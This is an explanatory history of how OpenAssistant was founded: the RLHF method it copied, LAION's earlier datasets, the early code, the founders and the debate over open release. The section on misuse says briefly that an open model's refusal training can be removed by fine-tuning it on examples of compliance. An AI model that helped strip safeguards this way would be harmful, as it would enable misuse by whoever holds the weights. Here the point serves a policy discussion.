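# The founding of OpenAssistant by LAION, Yannic Kilcher and volunteers

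## What open-source developers had and lacked when ChatGPT appeared

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build a chat assistant like OpenAI's ChatGPT, with code, training data and models that anyone could download and reuse. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open AI datasets, and Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, started it with volunteers from their online communities in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its main product was a large collection of conversations, most of them written and graded by people. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 contributors. The project ended in October 2023.

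### What OpenAI had published and what it had kept

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called the system a sibling of InstructGPT, a family of models from earlier that year, and said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. Most of the method was therefore already public. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had outlined it in January, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the details in March, including the number of training passes over the data. But OpenAI did not release the human-written training data or the models themselves, which customers could use only through an online interface. The paper's public code page offered only samples of the models' output.

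The recipe starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text. Ouyang and colleagues give "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example of the instructions people send. A base model may well respond with more writing exercises, because one exercise often follows another on a web page. Three steps turn the base model into a model that writes the story.

In the demonstration step, a person writes a good story about a wise frog, and the developers train the base model further on that prompt and reply, along with many similar pairs. This training is called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce its human data, after testing, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text.

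The ranking step needs less writing. The fine-tuned model produces several frog stories, between four and nine in OpenAI's case, and a person ranks them from best to worst. The developers ask for a ranking rather than scores because, as Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains, different people's scores for a single text are too inconsistent to be of much use. They then train a separate model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. Given a frog story nobody has read, it returns a number estimating how much people would like it.

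The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes new frog stories, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring stories more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much from its starting version. Without one, according to Hugging Face, it can produce gibberish that scores well.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. A trainer might ask for a story about a frog, write it, then ask for a shorter version and write that too. They could draw on a model's suggestions.

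Those who hoped to copy all this had some encouragement, because contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors who supplied the training data might favour a model built on their own taste, but Ouyang and colleagues found that a separate group, who had supplied none of it, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI put the extra training at under 2 per cent of the compute and data that had gone into the base model. A fairly small amount of careful human work thus accounted for much of the difference between a model that merely continues text and a usable assistant.

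### Kilcher's account of what was missing

Kilcher said in November 2023, on the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023) episode, that when ChatGPT came out "there was really nothing in the open-source space" that came close. Developers knew from the InstructGPT paper roughly what to do, but he said they lacked the base models and, "mainly", the datasets. Kilcher has a doctorate from ETH Zurich and is chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss company that makes AI tools for lawyers. His YouTube channel, on which he explains machine-learning papers and news, had over 230,000 subscribers by late 2023, and a Discord server (a group of chat rooms) had grown up around it.

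This description of December 2022 is a little too bleak, at least about models and code. EleutherAI, an open research collective, had already released GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. The Stanford computer scientist Christopher Ré, in *AI's Linux Moment*, counted 15 open language models at the start of 2023, with more on the way. Kilcher presumably meant that none was good enough to build a ChatGPT rival on. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, listed three actively developed open libraries for RLHF within two weeks of ChatGPT's release.

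He was close to right about data. The same Hugging Face article found one large public dataset of human feedback for a general language model, from the AI company Anthropic, and a few smaller ones for single tasks such as summarising. It presents the Anthropic data as material for training a reward model, so developers still needed human-written answers to use as demonstrations. Good ones were "very costly", it explains, because they often meant hiring part-time staff. Rankings cost less, but the usual 50,000 or so judgements were still probably more than a university lab could afford.

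OpenAI also had the advantage of a product. Its customers had typed most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT into an earlier version of the model. For the very first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues had to ask their contractors to make prompts up, since people seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. A group starting in December 2022 without a product would likewise have to find people willing to write both the questions and the answers.

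### How LAION had filled a similar gap for images

LAION's volunteers had responded to an OpenAI model before. Christoph Schuhmann, a LAION co-founder, teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg. The Japan Times (2023) described the organisation as his passion project, which he ran with a small team of volunteers when he was not teaching. In a 2023 interview with devmio, a platform for software developers, he traced LAION to early 2021, when OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. He was "totally shocked" by how good it was and asked on several Discord servers what it would take to make an open version.

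Philip Wang, a programmer known online as lucidrains, had a reputation for turning new papers into working code within days. He had written an open implementation of DALL-E, and a few people on Discord had trained it on small datasets, but they lacked a large one. Schuhmann suggested Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away. Many web images carry a short written description for readers who cannot see them, so a program could collect each image with its description. CLIP, a program OpenAI had released to the public, could then measure how well the two matched and discard the bad pairs.

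The early work was makeshift. Two more skilled programmers began an efficient version but dropped it because they were busy with GPT-J. In the spring of 2021 Schuhmann wrote what he called "spaghetti code" in Google Colab, a service for running programs in a browser, and asked for help on Discord. A 15-year-old answered and built a server that handed out small jobs to many Colab sessions. The group stored the results on Google Drive, which Schuhmann remembers as "a complete disaster", but about 50 sessions kept running, and within a few weeks the group had three million pairs. This attracted strangers. One offered 50 virtual machines that he did not need at work just then, and another offered a spare graphics card.

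After three months they had 413 million pairs. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) presented the dataset as "a community effort", and their author list includes people from a company, a technical university and a supercomputing centre, as well as others who listed no employer besides LAION. By Schuhmann's account, Hugging Face wrote to offer support less than an hour after the blog post went up. He then remarked on Discord that $5,000 would probably pay for a billion pairs, and someone agreed to cover it. The donor later became chief engineer of the image-generation company Midjourney.

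The group, which Schuhmann puts at about 100 people who knew each other by aliases, set up a legal association only at this stage. He told devmio that it "doesn't actually do anything" beyond holding a bank account. The next dataset, *LAION-5B* (2022), was more than ten times as large. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues started with some 50 billion images and filtered out around 90 per cent, leaving 5.85 billion pairs. *LAION Roars*, a summary of a Bloomberg profile of Schuhmann, gives the cost as roughly $10,000. Late in 2021, when the work was about 70 per cent done, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, offered the group computing time on Discord. He said he had worked in finance, and Schuhmann did not quite believe him until the login details arrived.

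That acquaintance led to LAION's best-known contribution. Schuhmann had trained a small model to estimate how attractive an image is, and had used it to pick out a subset of the collection. In 2022 Mostaque told him that he wanted to support Robin Rombach, a researcher on image generators, and Schuhmann sent Rombach the subset. Rombach's team used it to train the first prototype of Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI later released. LAION supplied data that the developers would otherwise have had to gather themselves but, as Schuhmann stressed, it did not build or run Stable Diffusion.

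By the end of 2022, LAION had settled ways of working. Anyone could join its Discord server, propose a project and ask the moderators for a channel. The group relied on donated computing, either idle processors on Stability AI's cluster or time on JUWELS, a German supercomputer at Jülich. Helmholtz (2023) reports that two of LAION's co-founders, Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, work at Jülich. LAION also published early and attached warnings. Schuhmann and colleagues said that LAION-5B was not a finished product and recommended it for academic research only.

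LAION's openness to newcomers would carry over to building a chat assistant, and so would the donated machines once there was something to train, but its way of collecting data would not. The web already held images paired with captions, so a volunteer could help by leaving a computer running overnight. It had no comparable store of instructions paired with careful replies. Spare graphics cards could not write good examples, so LAION would need far more people, and they would have to give the work their attention.

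### Why the other open attempts did not yet give people an assistant

CarperAI began before LAION and had been building tools for RLHF for many months when ChatGPT appeared. It announced itself as a new lab within EleutherAI, though one of its partners, the software company Humanloop, described it as a subsidiary of Stability AI. It planned to release a large open model trained to follow instructions; Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, gave the size as 70 billion parameters. Another partner was Scale AI, one of the two firms through which OpenAI had found contractors, so CarperAI had at least a plausible route to human feedback. By that winter, however, it had released only trlX, a code library for the reinforcement-learning step. According to Hugging Face, trlX could already handle models of around 33 billion parameters but was meant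 for engineers with experience at that scale.

Wang, whose DALL-E code had helped start LAION, opened a code repository on 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, with the description "Basically ChatGPT but with PaLM", according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. He had written a program with the same architecture as PaLM, Google's large language model, and added RLHF to it. At the end of the month, the technology site TechCrunch called it the first open-source equivalent of ChatGPT but suggested that readers might struggle to run it, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Other Software Projects Are Now Trying to Replicate ChatGPT*.

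But such code only describes how to train a model and doesn't include the parameters that training produces. A language model's abilities lie in those parameters, and it produces noise until someone sets them by running the program over a vast amount of text. Training on the demonstrations and rankings comes after that. Wang wrote on the project's GitHub page, *PaLM RLHF*: "There is no trained model. This is just the ship and overall map." He said that producing a trained model would take millions of dollars' worth of computing and data, as well as experienced people to guide the work.

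Little had changed by January 2023, when Anthony Alford of the software news site InfoQ reported on the efforts of LAION, CarperAI and Wang. According to FOSSlife's summary of his report, *Open Source Implementations of ChatGPT Training Algorithm Released*, all three had published training code but none had a trained model to offer. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, still predicted ten open reproductions of ChatGPT within six months.

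Ré, writing that same month, saw the need for data as a reason for optimism. Contributing to Linux, the free operating system, had required a fairly narrow set of skills, but much of the work in AI was now about data, which far more people could help with. He had LAION's image collection in mind as an example. On his project's page, Wang directed anyone who wanted to replicate ChatGPT in the open to LAION.

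## December 2022: the founders, the code repository and the Discord servers

LAION's volunteers had a code repository four days after Wang opened his. According to Ecosyste.ms, it has been on LAION's account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, since 05:24 UTC on 13 December 2022. The volunteers wanted to copy ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November, so the project almost certainly began in the thirteen days between those dates, probably as a conversation on Discord.

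### The first changes to the code, and a new name

Contributors on GitHub usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can review before it enters the shared code. Pull request number 1 in LAION's *Releases*, the list of changes that accompanies each version, is Kilcher's. He corrected "alemic" to "alembic", the name of a tool for managing changes to a database. Someone had therefore already added database code directly to the repository. Kilcher may have been correcting his own typo, but LAION's list omits changes made without a pull request, so it does not show who made the first one.

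Six people made the first fifteen pull requests. Kilcher made six, including a local test database and a bare text interface for trying out tasks. A contributor with the username fozziethebeat rebuilt the website on a new framework and added logins. Köpf wrote the first versioned script for setting up the database and began storing volunteers' tasks in it. BirgerMoell made three pull requests, working on a Discord bot and editing the README, the text on the repository's front page. MattAlexMiracle added a method for merging several people's rankings into one, so the group was already preparing for the ranking step of OpenAI's recipe.

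The volunteers first called the project Open-Chat-GPT. Two early pages on Notion, a service for shared notes, still have the old name, though neither has a date. On one, the volunteers said they worked on LAION's Discord server and told newcomers to message "Birger", almost certainly BirgerMoell, for help. The page's opening promise, to "give everyone access to a great chat based large language model", later became the opening of the README, with only the project's name changed.

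On the other Notion page, LAION's volunteers introduced themselves as "a collection of communities around the LAION and Yannic Kilcher Discord servers". That page used both project names. Its code link ended in Open-Chat-GPT, but its project board was called Open-Assistant, and newcomers could look for "open-chat-gpt" channels on LAION's server or an "open-assistant" channel on Kilcher's. The page with only the old name and only LAION's server is probably older. If so, Kilcher's community may have joined a project that LAION's had begun. The evidence is thin, though, because whoever wrote the older page may have listed only the server they used, and Kilcher was submitting code from the first pull request on.

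The new name was in use by 29 December, when Mill (2022), in *Open Assistant*, copied part of the README into a public notebook. The passages come from the plan and vision that Kilcher had added in pull request 62. Ecosyste.ms has a field for a repository's earlier names but lists none for this one, so the change may have come within days of the start, or the index may have missed it.

There seems to be no written explanation for the change. One likely reason is that "ChatGPT" was the name of OpenAI's product. Another is that the aim had grown. On Notion, the volunteers had described their work as "an open replication of ChatGPT", but in his text for the README, Kilcher promised to go further. By 31 December, Slashdot had carried TechCrunch's report that LAION was "spearheading a project to replicate ChatGPT". The report did not name any of the founders.

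### The four co-founders

*We Need Your Help!* (Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues, 2023), a short appeal for contributors dated 5 February 2023, lists Kilcher, Andreas Köpf, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann each as "Project co-founder". It also lists Köpf as "Team Lead".

Köpf was an experienced engineer and manager. According to *Interview Andreas Köpf*, published by SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, he joined the software company PROVISIO in 1998 and rose over twenty years from software engineer to chief software architect and then chief executive. In 2014 he founded Xamla, a robotics and computer vision start-up. He also co-wrote the 2019 paper on PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks and the kind of software OpenAssistant would need.

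Köpf did much of his early work on the backend, the part of the system that stores contributions and assigns each volunteer's next task. His largest piece of work may have been what LAION listed as the "message tree state machine". As Kilcher and colleagues explain, a volunteer writes an opening question, and the program gives it to several others to check. If they mark it as spam, the conversation stops. Otherwise the program keeps handing out small tasks until the conversation reaches its planned size. One person answers the question, another rates the answer, somebody else writes a follow-up, and others rank competing answers. No volunteer has to stay for a whole conversation, and little is lost when one leaves halfway, which matters when nobody is being paid.

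It is harder to tell what Köpf decided as team lead, because the founders probably settled most things in chat. One sign of his standing is pull request 182, in which he renamed the objects in the database and marked this as a breaking change, meaning that programs built on the old names would stop working. Another volunteer then adapted the website. By spring 2023, according to LAION's later release notes, he had moved on to training models, including the reward model that scores an assistant's replies.

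Kilcher helped build OpenAssistant as well as publicize it. He made more of the first fifteen pull requests than anyone else and wrote the plan in the README. In the spring he was still writing code, by then for running the finished models on servers so that the public could chat with them. He played down his part on the Super Data Science Podcast in November 2023, calling himself "mostly the noisemaker" and saying that others had done considerably more work. He said he had used his platform to make the project popular, which mattered because the project depended on attracting strangers. The podcast's host, Jon Krohn, said that he had first noticed OpenAssistant through Kilcher's announcement on YouTube.

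PLI, an American organisation that trains lawyers, describes Nguyen as a former partner at a large law firm who worked on technology deals and intellectual property, and as co-founder of ontocord.ai, a start-up for "responsible Artificial Intelligence". A lawyer who knew about licensing and privacy would have been useful to a project that planned to publish text by thousands of strangers. It is unclear whether he did legal work for OpenAssistant, and none of the early pull requests is recognisably his.

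The name of his company, ontocord, does appear on related data. The Open Instruction Generalist dataset was a separate LAION effort to produce instructions and answers in bulk, mostly by machine. LAION had released a set of about 40 million examples and a smaller one of 200,000, and hoped eventually to reach a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Volunteers also helped make two sets of safety examples, of 66,000 and 134,000, for teaching a model to flag instructions that need moderation. These two sets are stored under ontocord's name on Hugging Face.

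OIG's makers wanted to get a good assistant from simple fine-tuning on a huge amount of data of middling quality, without RLHF, while OpenAssistant was asking people to write and rank a much smaller amount carefully. OIG gave LAION a fallback in case the volunteers did not turn up. The two teams were on friendly terms, and in spring 2023 Köpf added code for loading OIG data into OpenAssistant's training runs.

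Schuhmann's contribution is the least visible. He co-founded LAION and co-wrote the dataset paper, but no early pull request is recognisably his either. He probably mattered most as the link to LAION's community, whose Discord server had been its "nerve center" since March 2021, according to *LAION Roars*. Moell was the contact for newcomers who needed help and contributed to the project's first code, but he is not on the list of founders. The four titles record who represented the project in February 2023, which may differ from who was there in the first week.

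### How volunteers found work

A newcomer in December could start without asking permission. The volunteers kept a public board of tasks, and according to the Notion page, anything in the "Todo" column without a name on it was "up for grabs". Someone who took a task made a personal copy of the code, changed it there and submitted a pull request. One early task, number 67, was to let people submit a form by pressing the enter key. A first-time contributor submitted the fix as pull request 69. GitHub numbers tasks and pull requests in a single sequence, so only one other item had come in between.

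Under LAION's published rules for contributors, the review of a code change ended once "at least one owning reviewer" had approved it. Each owner was responsible for one part of the code, and volunteers could become owners through their contributions, so the founders did not have to read every change themselves. For example, a contributor called andrewm4894 built a trial version of the project's documentation site and soon afterwards became the owner of the documentation folder. Six people had contributed pull requests by the first early version, and nineteen had done so by the seventh.

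The slide deck *Vision & Roadmap* divided the project into eight "main efforts". OpenAssistant's organisers put data collection at the centre and called it "the bulk of the work", so people who could not program could still do the most important job. Other volunteers would write the data collection software, or add leaderboards and similar features to make the work more fun. The remaining groups would scrape and clean existing text from the web, generate more data from small amounts, train models, run the servers, and work on privacy and safety. In later documentation LAION reduced the list to four areas: writing and ranking replies, preparing datasets, training models, and developing the website and backend.

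Most of the developers talked on Discord, and contributors were asked in the documentation to join the server or comment on GitHub before making any major change. The founders also meant to collect data on Discord. According to the slides, a bot would run alongside the website so that people could do tasks without leaving the chat. Moell worked on the first version of the bot, Köpf rewrote part of it, and another volunteer then rebuilt it with a different software library, all within the repository's first 135 numbered items.

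By the end of the project, Ecosyste.ms had counted 2,893 commits (saved changes to the code) by 326 people. Its measure of how evenly they shared the commits implies that the most active contributor made only about one in eight. Commits vary greatly in size and don't include work done in chat, but no single person wrote most of OpenAssistant.

### What LAION was responsible for

LAION owned the GitHub account and hosted the documentation on its website, but its formal duties were narrow. In the acknowledgements to their paper, Kilcher and colleagues thank it for legal input and for acting as "the website addressee". LAION was presumably the site's legal contact, which German law requires many websites to name. As a registered association, it could fill that role more easily than a loose group of volunteers on two chat servers.

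According to the paper, Redmond AI provided the computing power to train the models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face provided it to run the finished models.

Journalists often gave LAION a larger role. Computer Weekly's *Open Assistant, the launch of a ‘ChatGPT replicant’* described the software as "developed under LAION", which is fair if it refers to LAION's name and community but misleading if it suggests an employer directing its staff. On 15 April 2023, the day of the first data release, Oliver Stanley, one of the developers, more accurately called it "a volunteer project in collaboration with LAION-AI" in *Open Assistant Release* (Stanley, 2023).

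### December or January, one founder or four

Stanley also wrote that he had been working on OpenAssistant for the last four months, so he began in about mid-December. The Decoder, an AI news site, also dated the project's start to December, shortly after ChatGPT's release. The repository's creation date and Mill's copy of the README show that work began before January, although the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAssistant is Completed* (Willison, 2023) that the project "started in January". He was writing in November 2023, in a short note about the project's end, and may have been thinking of when the public first heard of it.

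Accounts differ on who should be credited with founding OpenAssistant. Willison, writing about Kilcher's appearance on YouTube, called him the "project founder", and Krohn, announcing his interview with Kilcher for the Super Data Science Podcast, called him the "creator of OpenAssistant". These appearances may explain why they singled him out. Kilcher himself objected to taking the credit, and in February he had shared the title of founder with three others.

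Silke Hahn, writing for the German technology site Heise when the first models came out, named Köpf and Kilcher as the driving force, together with the LAION community. This fits the code, since both men were building central parts of the system in December and were still doing so in the spring. It is also consistent with there being four founders, because a founder need not go on to do most of the engineering. The Decoder named the same four as the February appeal, but it may well have taken the names from the project, so its article adds little independent support. The founders' own list remains the best evidence, because they published it within two months of the start, when any of the others involved could have objected.

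None of this shows who first proposed the project. Kilcher later said on the podcast that the idea of an open version was "fairly straightforward" and that "we just grabbed the momentum and organized around that", but he did not name anyone. He may be right that the idea was straightforward, since Wang had begun his own version by 9 December and many people on both Discord servers must have had the same thought that week.

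## What the founders set out to build, and why they wanted it open

By the end of December 2022, the founders wanted more than an open copy of ChatGPT. "We are not going to stop at replicating ChatGPT," Kilcher wrote in the README, in a passage that Mill copied on 29 December. The assistant he described would do "meaningful work" as well as write emails and cover letters. It would look up information while it worked and use APIs, which let one program send requests to another. Anyone could personalise or extend it, and it would be small enough to run on consumer hardware.

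### An assistant between people and their other software

The founders described the assistant in more detail in the *Vision & Roadmap* slides, which are undated but treat January 2023 as still to come. ChatGPT, as OpenAI first released it, could draft an email asking a dentist for a new appointment. The planned assistant could also find the practice's opening hours with a search engine, check the user's calendar and send the email. Its developers would use written descriptions and demonstrations to teach it how to use each new service, and other programmers could build it into their own products.

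Looking things up was also meant to keep the model small enough for consumer hardware. A language model that answers from memory has to store its facts in its parameters, which take up space on the machine that runs it. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the best consumer graphics cards (GPUs) of 2022 had 24. The founders wrote that with outside knowledge there would be "no need for billions of parameters". That went too far, since a model needs a good many parameters to handle language well, even if it looks facts up. GPT-J, the first base model on their own list, had six billion. But six billion would take only 12 gigabytes, so the hardware goal was within reach. LAION later specified in its documentation that the model should run on "a single high-end consumer GPU".

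The vision on the next slide was far larger. OpenAssistant would become "the single, unifying platform that all other systems use to interface with humans". People would talk to the assistant, and it would operate the bank's website, the office software and the phone for them. Whoever controls such a platform has great power over what passes through it, and the founders later made a similar complaint about large companies. They presumably thought open code made their platform different, because dissatisfied users could copy it and run their own version. If many people did so, though, there would no longer be a single platform. The volunteers had not yet trained a model, so the vision was probably meant more to motivate people than to serve as a plan.

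The founders planned to produce a basic version as soon as possible, then add search, quick personalisation and the use of outside tools in the first quarter of 2023. In the second quarter they hoped to add extensions by other developers, control of devices, and "multi-modality", the ability to handle images or sound as well as text.

### Fifty thousand demonstrations

For the basic version, the founders meant to follow InstructGPT closely, starting with demonstrations. Kilcher set a goal of more than 50,000 in the README. In a footnote to their slides, the founders noted that InstructGPT had used 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 samples for its three steps. Ouyang and colleagues explain that contractors wrote replies to the 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for the 33,000, while the last 31,000 were prompts used for reinforcement learning without human replies or rankings. Kilcher's goal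 was therefore nearly four times the number of demonstrations OpenAI had used. The founders gave no reason for the higher target, but OpenAI had screened its writers and a project open to everyone could not, so it made sense to allow for some poor work.

Existing data would not have been enough on its own. Researchers had already rewritten many public language datasets as instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on one such collection, FLAN. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN-trained model 78 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to public datasets usually containing tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, compared with about 57 per cent for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

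The founders treated ready-made text as a supplement. They planned to collect instructions and answers from Quora, Stack Overflow and suitable Reddit forums, and they considered training an "instruction detector" to find usable posts on Twitter. Existing question-and-answer datasets would serve as "pseudo-data" so that people could try the training code before volunteers had written anything.

By 4 January they had described the real data in a second set of slides, OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*. They wanted conversations in which one participant, the prompter, has a task and the other, the assistant, tries to fulfil it. The prompter may clarify the task or change their mind. One example begins with "Teach me Chess" and soon turns to how to cheat.

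Volunteers would add alternative messages at each turn, so a conversation would grow into a tree. In the founders' diagram, one opening prompt has two replies, the replies have four follow-ups between them, and the follow-ups have five further replies, for a total of 12 messages. Developers can train a model on any of the assistant's messages together with the conversation that leads up to it. The branches also provide several answers to the same question, so the answers can be ranked.

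The founders considered four base models: GPT-J; GPT-JT, a further-trained version of GPT-J; Flan-T5, which Google had already trained on instructions; and CodeGen, a Salesforce model for writing programs. They called CodeGen "surprisingly promising". Anyone could download all four, and the largest had 16 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3. The founders planned to test their ideas on a small scale before using a large computing cluster.

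### From rankings to a score

In the next step of the README's plan, the trained model writes several replies to each prompt and volunteers rank them. Kilcher wanted several people to rank each set independently, because some contributors would be unreliable or even malicious. Even careful people disagree, and the contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. The organisers could not tell whether a single odd ranking was sabotage or a difference in taste, but they could measure how far people agreed if they had several rankings of the same replies.

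Ranking makes good use of a volunteer's time. Someone who puts four replies in the order A, B, C, D has judged six pairs: A against B, C and D, B against C and D, and C against D. Judging those pairs separately would mean reading 12 replies instead of four. Ranking K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine replies give 36.

Three of the six judgements (A over B, B over C, C over D) imply the other three, however, so the six are not independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, meaning that it learned its particular examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computing because the model had to read each reply only once.

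For a single pair, the reward model's training tries to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here r_better is the model's score for the reply that people ranked higher, r_worse is its score for the other reply, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the higher-ranked reply.

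If a volunteer ranks one frog story above another and the model gives both a score of 2, the gap is 0, the estimated chance that the first story is preferred is one half, and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the better story's score to 3, the gap becomes 1, the chance rises to 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313. If the model instead scored the better story 1 point below the other, the loss would be 1.313. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model gets wrong. For a full ranking, OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs.

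Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. OpenAI shifted the finished scores so that its contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The OpenAssistant founders also considered active learning, in which a program picks the examples whose ranking would teach the model most. They expected this to reduce the number of rankings needed "drastically".

For the last step, they planned to use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as OpenAI, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the model can change in each update. This step needs prompts but no new human judgements. The improved model would then write new replies for volunteers to rank, and the cycle would repeat to keep the reward model up to date with the kind of replies the assistant was writing.

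The project soon departed from this part of the plan. Kilcher and colleagues explain that volunteers ranked replies written by other people, because the organisers were already collecting those rankings to check quality. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* left the ranking of model-written replies for the future. Volunteers could therefore start ranking before there was a model, but the reward model was trained on human-written replies and then used to judge machine-written ones. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why reinforcement learning helped their models less than it had helped OpenAI's.

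The founders wanted to move fast "while we still have momentum". They promised a usable first assistant, including reinforcement learning, in January 2023, but the first release came in April. In the slides of 4 January, they expected to open data collection to the public on the 15th. That would have left just over two weeks to gather 50,000 demonstrations (about 3,000 a day), rank replies and train the models.

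### Three arguments for openness

In December, Kilcher wrote only briefly about why the assistant should be open, mostly arguing that anyone should be able to run and adapt it. The founders argued for openness at greater length during 2023, when the project was already well known, so their later arguments may not exactly match their original reasons.

In *AI as a Superpower*, his June interview with devmio, Schuhmann (2023) suggested replacing "AI" with "superpowers" in the sentence "AI should be open source". He imagined that only OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, perhaps two governments and a handful of other companies had them. Even if the governments meant well, he said, the companies might only want to sell products. They could also deny anyone access because they thought a request unethical or because it competed with something of their own. If everybody had superpowers, some people would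 do harm with them, but Schuhmann thought most people were "relatively nice" and could use their own powers to stop the rest.

He also imagined that a hundred teachers could write step-by-step explanations of school subjects, and that developers could use these explanations to train an open model for children who had an old phone and internet access but no school. He thought his mother, who was 83 and often lonely, might enjoy an assistant that remembered her stories.

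The weak point in the thought experiment is its assumption that a well-meaning majority can defend against a malicious minority. Being in the majority matters little if one person can do damage in a day that thousands of others need years to repair. Schuhmann treated the choice mainly as one between optimism and pessimism about people, but even an optimist could worry about a technology that makes attack much easier than defence.

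In their paper, Kilcher and colleagues made a narrower but stronger argument than Schuhmann's. They wrote that alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, depends on human feedback that only a few laboratories could afford to collect. They called this a "monopolization of access to quality data" and said it kept other researchers out of some of the most important work of the time. This argument justifies publishing conversations and rankings for universities to study, but an assistant for everyone needs further justification. Kilcher and colleagues also recommended using their models only for academic research and warned that the models might behave unsafely. That advice is hard to reconcile with the README's promise to give everyone access to a great chat model.

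Kilcher's idea of alignment differed somewhat from that of many people who worry about AI. On the Super Data Science Podcast in November 2023, he distinguished an assistant that does what people ask, with the right amount of detail and effort, from one that shares human ethics or "doesn't destroy us at some point". He was "a big fan" of the first kind, but said of the second, "I don't know how to engage with that, honestly," because the conversation turned to philosophy almost at once. He conceded that a model that respected human rights was probably better than one that didn't.

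The plan he wrote for OpenAssistant fits the first kind. A model trained on rankings learns which replies people like, and someone who makes a dangerous request may like a helpful reply. OpenAI had faced this conflict too. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user in the training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only when they evaluated the finished models.

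### The objection from misuse

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users, and fix a fault for everyone at once. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights, the files that contain the model's parameters. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the European think tank CFG points out that nobody can recall released weights, and that thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate.

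Removing the safeguards takes no special technique. A developer can use supervised fine-tuning to teach an assistant to refuse certain requests, and somebody else can undo that training by fine-tuning it again on examples of the assistant complying. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, anyone can retrain a downloaded model this way, even if its maker had trained it never to help with hacking. The low cost that made OpenAssistant feasible for volunteers also makes this retraining feasible.

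OpenAssistant's safeguards were fairly light. Kilcher and colleagues based the guidelines for contributors on informed consent. Under them, the assistant was to warn people about a dangerous activity instead of refusing to discuss whole subjects, but turn down illegal or highly inappropriate requests. An operator could add a second model to filter what users typed, but anyone running a private copy could leave it out. Hahn noted in her Heise report on the first models that the assistant censored itself less than ChatGPT. Schuhmann would probably have approved, since he had given a company's refusal of an "unethical" request as an example of the power he feared. Critics of open release see such refusals as a protection.

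Schuhmann replied that secrecy only postpones the problem. If a few large companies developed these systems in private, he told devmio, the models would eventually leak or someone would copy them, and society would be "not prepared at all". Open release gives university laboratories time to find the faults while the systems are still weak. He gave the example of LAION's image collection, which contained questionable pictures the group had failed to filter out. But because the index was public, artists could use a search tool to find their own work and ask for its removal.

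He took the same position in spring 2023, when AI researchers and executives called in an open letter for a pause in training the most powerful models. Hahn reported in *Open-source AI* that LAION instead wanted faster research, on a large computing cluster shared between countries. Schuhmann told Tim Smith of the news site Sifted that legislating for a slowdown was "a lost battle" because models would get more powerful anyway, and that it would be better to help citizens and researchers keep pace.

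Kilcher spoke more bluntly when the podcast's host raised the argument that closed models at least allow control. He said the companies would hold that control and use it over everyone else. He also said that large companies drafted and lobbied for the rules that governed them, and that critics had an interest in raising alarm because it brought them attention. He thought that, historically, opening a system to scrutiny by as many people as possible had almost always turned out better.

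Some of this doesn't answer the objection. A critic who enjoys attention may still be right. Ordinary software does become safer when many people inspect it, but largely because its maintainers can release a fix that most users will install. Someone who wants to use a model for harm will keep the unfixed copy. Schuhmann's point about preparation is harder to dismiss, if he was right that others would soon match the closed models anyway.

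The assistant that the founders could build in early 2023 would have posed only a modest danger. Their candidate base models were already public and much smaller than GPT-3, so removing the assistant's trained restraints would have given a wrongdoer few new capabilities. The assistant on their roadmap would have controlled devices and other people's software, making misuse a much more serious concern.

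### What the founders have said since

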